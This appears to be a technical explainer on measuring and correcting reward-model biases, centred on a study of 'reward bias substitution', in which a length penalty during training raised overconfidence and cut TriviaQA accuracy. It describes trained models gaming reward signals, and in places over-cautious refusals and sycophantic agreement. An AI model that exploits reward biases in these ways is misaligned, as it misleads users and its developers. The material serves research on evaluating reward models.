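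A standard reward model returns a single score, which doesn't show which response it rates as more accurate or warmer. ArmoRM has named components, but some of them may not measure the qualities they are named for. An analyst can instead use the shared-readings method, taking readings from fact checks, human raters or a panel of LLM judges and using the same readings in both regressions from the worked conjoint study. The ratios among the weights could then show, for example, whether the reward model gives warmth more weight relative to accuracy than labelers do. For LLM judges, using the majority's readings barely reduced predictive accuracy, but nobody has shown that the same is true of reward models.

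This method cannot distinguish how well a reward model detects an attribute from how heavily the model weights it. The same is true for labelers unless the analyst also asks them which response is more accurate. PRISM participants rated attributes such as accuracy for their favorite answers, but those ratings do not show what a reward model detects.

The analyst could test separately whether the reward model detects errors at all by having it score pairs of short answers that differ only in correctness. If it scores the correct version higher, it can detect that error and use it in the score. The analyst could then fit the weights only to longer responses containing errors of this kind. If accuracy still had a small weight relative to length or warmth, a failure to detect errors would be a less likely explanation, though the reward model might still miss errors in a long answer that it would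 detect in a short one.

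## What happens when a reward model is corrected for one attribute

A developer who knows how many points a reward model gives for length can subtract them. In the imaginary conjoint study, the reward model added 0.45 points per 100 extra words, so the developer could subtract 0.45 points per 100 words from every score before training a language model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a correction can pass every test on a fixed set of responses and still make the trained model worse.

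### Subtracting a valuation

Linear reliance is the list of coefficients in the best linear approximation of a reward on a given set of responses:

r(response) = g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + … + remainder

The best approximation is the one with the smallest average squared remainder, so this is a hedonic regression of scores on attributes. In a second version, Lamparth and colleagues first subtract each prompt's average from the scores and attributes, which does the same job as SEAL's pair term. The correction for length removes one part of the sum:

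corrected r = r − g₁ × length

The residuals from a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with every attribute in it. Subtracting length times its fitted coefficient from the reward scores does not change those residuals, so the same regression on the corrected scores gives a coefficient of zero for length and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

For example, suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a long answer and 0.8 points for a confident one, and the language model usually hedges in its long answers. The last two columns show the results of Lambert's formula for the ideally trained model, with the drift penalty λ set to 0.5.

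| Answer | Share before training | Original score | Corrected score | Share after training on original | Share after training on corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, hedged | 10% | 0 | 0 | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| Short, confident | 40% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 22.8% | 66.6% |
| Long, hedged | 40% | 1.0 | 0 | 34.0% | 13.4% |
| Long, confident | 10% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 42.1% | 16.6% |

Before the correction, long answers score 1 point more than equally confident short ones. Afterward they score the same, so the coefficient on length falls from 1 to 0. Confident answers score 0.8 points more than hedged ones of the same length both before and after the correction, so the coefficient on confidence stays at 0.8.

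Yet the correction makes the trained model more confident. A model trained on the original scores gives confident answers 65 percent of the time, and one trained on the corrected scores does so 83 percent of the time. The bonus for length had raised the scores of hedged answers, most of which were long. Removing it widened the average lead of confident answers over hedged ones from 0.2 points to 0.8. The regression did not show this change because it holds length fixed, which training does not.

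When the attributes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, Lamparth and colleagues derive the size of the effect:

change in average confidence = −ρ × g₁ / λ

Here ρ is the correlation between the length and the confidence of the starting model's responses. If ρ is negative, removing a reward for length raises confidence.

### New responses, new coefficients

The reward in this example is an exact sum, so training changes the mix of answers, but a regression on the trained model's answers would give the same coefficients as before. Real reward models are not exact sums, and their coefficients can change too. Suppose a reward model adds half a point per 100 words up to 300 words and nothing for further words. A regression on answers under 300 words estimates half a point per 100 words. Subtracting that amount from the reward of every answer, including longer ones, penalizes each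 word past 300.

Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that includes the square of length. Lowering the average length in the test set by 1.5 standard deviations changed the measured length coefficient from 1.0 to −1.4. Subtracting the length effect estimated with the 1.0 coefficient reduced true quality, while subtracting the one estimated with −1.4 improved it.

Similar evidence comes from direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. An analyst can still calculate the reward that the trained model implies. Park and colleagues (2024), whose results Lamparth and colleagues review, found that this implied reward correlated only weakly with length in the preference data but substantially in the trained model's own responses. Even after training with a length penalty, length explained 19 to 37 percent of the variation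 in the implied reward on those responses in 11 of 12 settings. A regression on a preference dataset, such as SEAL's, may therefore miss much of what a reward encourages during training.

### Training with a length penalty

To test a correction in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning on this score:

training score = r − p × (tokens / 100)

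The rewards came from Skywork Llama 8B, apparently the same reward model that Fein and colleagues tested for hedging. The penalty p was 0, 4 or 8, with four training runs for each value. The researchers measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and TriviaQA, where the trained model writes its own answers. For TriviaQA, the model also gave a probability that each answer was right. The table gives averages, with 95 percent intervals for the measures that changed.

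| Measure | Before training | p = 0 | p = 4 | p = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |

Without a penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to their starting values, so the penalty caused the changes, rather than reinforcement learning in general. At the higher penalty, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Confidence also became less useful for predicting which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked.

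Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when correcting one attribute shifts training pressure onto another without improving true quality. In their explanation, reward models penalize hedging, as Fein and colleagues found, and a length penalty discourages it further.

The evidence that training pressure moved to confidence is still indirect. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points. The researchers did not measure how much the reward model valued confidence in the trained model's responses. The penalty may also have reduced accuracy in some other way. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty often worsens performance even when the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so that confident wording cannot raise it.

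The penalties were also fixed in advance instead of being matched to how much the reward model valued length. Unpenalized training added only 12 tokens to the average answer. The smaller penalty brought length back to about its starting point, and the loss of accuracy was not statistically clear. The clearest harm came from the larger penalty, which more than undid the lengthening and left answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment used only one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the wide interval for accuracy suggests that the four runs differed considerably.

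Optimization pressure could also shift to other attributes. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to other language models and saw over-cautious refusals late in training, but they did not compare the refusal rate with an unpenalized model's. Lamparth and colleagues also analyzed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the user's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might favor agreement. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the model abandoned a correct answer when challenged.

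### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in the set.

The proof uses a reward model that gives equal weight to length, confidence and quality, although only quality matters. The correction removes the weight on length. The test set, the reward model and the correction stay the same, so the test results do not change either. Only the starting language model changes, which changes the correlations between length and the other two attributes.

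| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | None | Rises | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Falls | Rises | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | Falls | Falls | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | None | Falls | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length lowers quality if longer answers from the starting model tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse. The test set contains no information about which kind of model the developer will train. The label "substitution" covers any change in another unwanted attribute, including improvements such as a fall in unjustified confidence.

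The result assumes that training reaches the ideal solution in Lambert's formula, that scores are bounded, and that no attribute duplicates the others. It also assumes that each attribute can vary while the rest stay fixed, which is only roughly true of prose. The proof shows that identical test results can hide opposite outcomes, but not how often this happens. Fixed tests are still informative, though far from decisive. In experiments by Wen and colleagues (2025), the benchmark accuracy of ten reward models had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 with results after reinforcement learning.

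If the test responses come from the starting model, however, a developer who knows λ can estimate what the trained model will write by weighting each response in proportion to e^(r/λ), as in the example with four kinds of answers. This works poorly if training favors responses that the starting model almost never produces.

A matching positive result shows that a tester can always classify the outcome using responses from two models, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The tester must also know the true quality of those responses and have a list of the unwanted attributes. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by changes in average true quality and in the average level of each unwanted attribute. In practice, true quality is hard to measure. If the researchers had used only MMLU to measure it, the length penalty would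 have looked harmless.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published works on correcting biased rewards. None reported enough evidence to certify success.

| Evidence reported | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other unwanted attributes were not adequately tracked | 12 |
| No isolated measure of the correction's effect on quality after training or selection | 13 |

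No study measured confidence in the responses that training or selection produced. ArmoRM is in the last group because its developers did not train a language model on its adjusted scores. The standard is new and strict, so the survey mostly documents missing evidence. Many of the corrections may still have worked.

Two of the five failures come from the researchers' own tests, in which five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) corrects for length by subtracting a smooth curve that relates scores to length. Across all answers to AlpacaEval prompts, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model chooses only among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The sign of the within-prompt correlation also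 reversed for three of the five models. The selected answers got worse for two models, got better for two and stayed about the same for one. This is a practical reason to include a prompt or pair term in a hedonic regression, as the SEAL and PRISM studies did.

In the other correction, Fein and colleagues removed a length direction from the activations. This improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models, whose corrected versions won 51.5 to 54.4 percent of length-controlled comparisons with the uncorrected ones. The corrected AllenAI model won 46.2 percent.

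### Corrections that still help

Leaving a strong length bias uncorrected also has drawbacks. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of answers from the language model Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales rewards to discourage needless length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, from 77.2 to 92.8. The benchmark does not measure whether the answers also became overconfident, but the higher score is evidence against the idea that controlling length must reduce quality.

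Tracking several attributes may help more than correcting one. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* tested reward models on prompts unlike their training data and used a larger reward model to measure quality. ODIN, a method that separates length from quality, improved quality modestly when the reward model picked the best of several answers, but quality fell during reinforcement learning. Combining an ordinary reward model with one that rates several attributes gave steady gains in both settings, although the ordinary model alone did better at picking answers. Training both kinds of scoring together worked best. The larger reward model may share some of the smaller ones' biases, so these gains also need checking against human judgments or verified facts.

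### What to sample and what to track

To compare a reward model with labelers, an analyst should use the responses the labelers judged. To predict the effects of training, the analyst also needs responses from the starting model and from models trained on the original and corrected rewards. Picking the best of many answers can substitute for full training and takes less compute. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models from different families, because the same correction can help one and harm another.

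They also recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy together, alongside correctness. Miao and colleagues' observations are a reason to add refusals. The analyst should report the average of each attribute as well as its coefficient, since the averages can change while the coefficients stay fixed. The spread of the scores also matters, because halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling λ, even though the ranking of responses stays the same.

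Higher-quality responses from the trained models, as judged by a measure independent of the reward, would be strong evidence that a correction worked if the other tracked attributes showed no detectable change. This evidence would not rule out changes in untracked attributes.

If quality does not rise, the developer can try subtracting only a fraction of the estimated valuation. If some fraction improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length was probably a useful indicator of quality. The developer can use the labelers' own valuations to choose the first fraction to try. In the imaginary study, the reward model's excess over the labelers was 0.225 points per 100 words when both valued correctness equally, so the developer would start by subtracting half of the 0.45 points.
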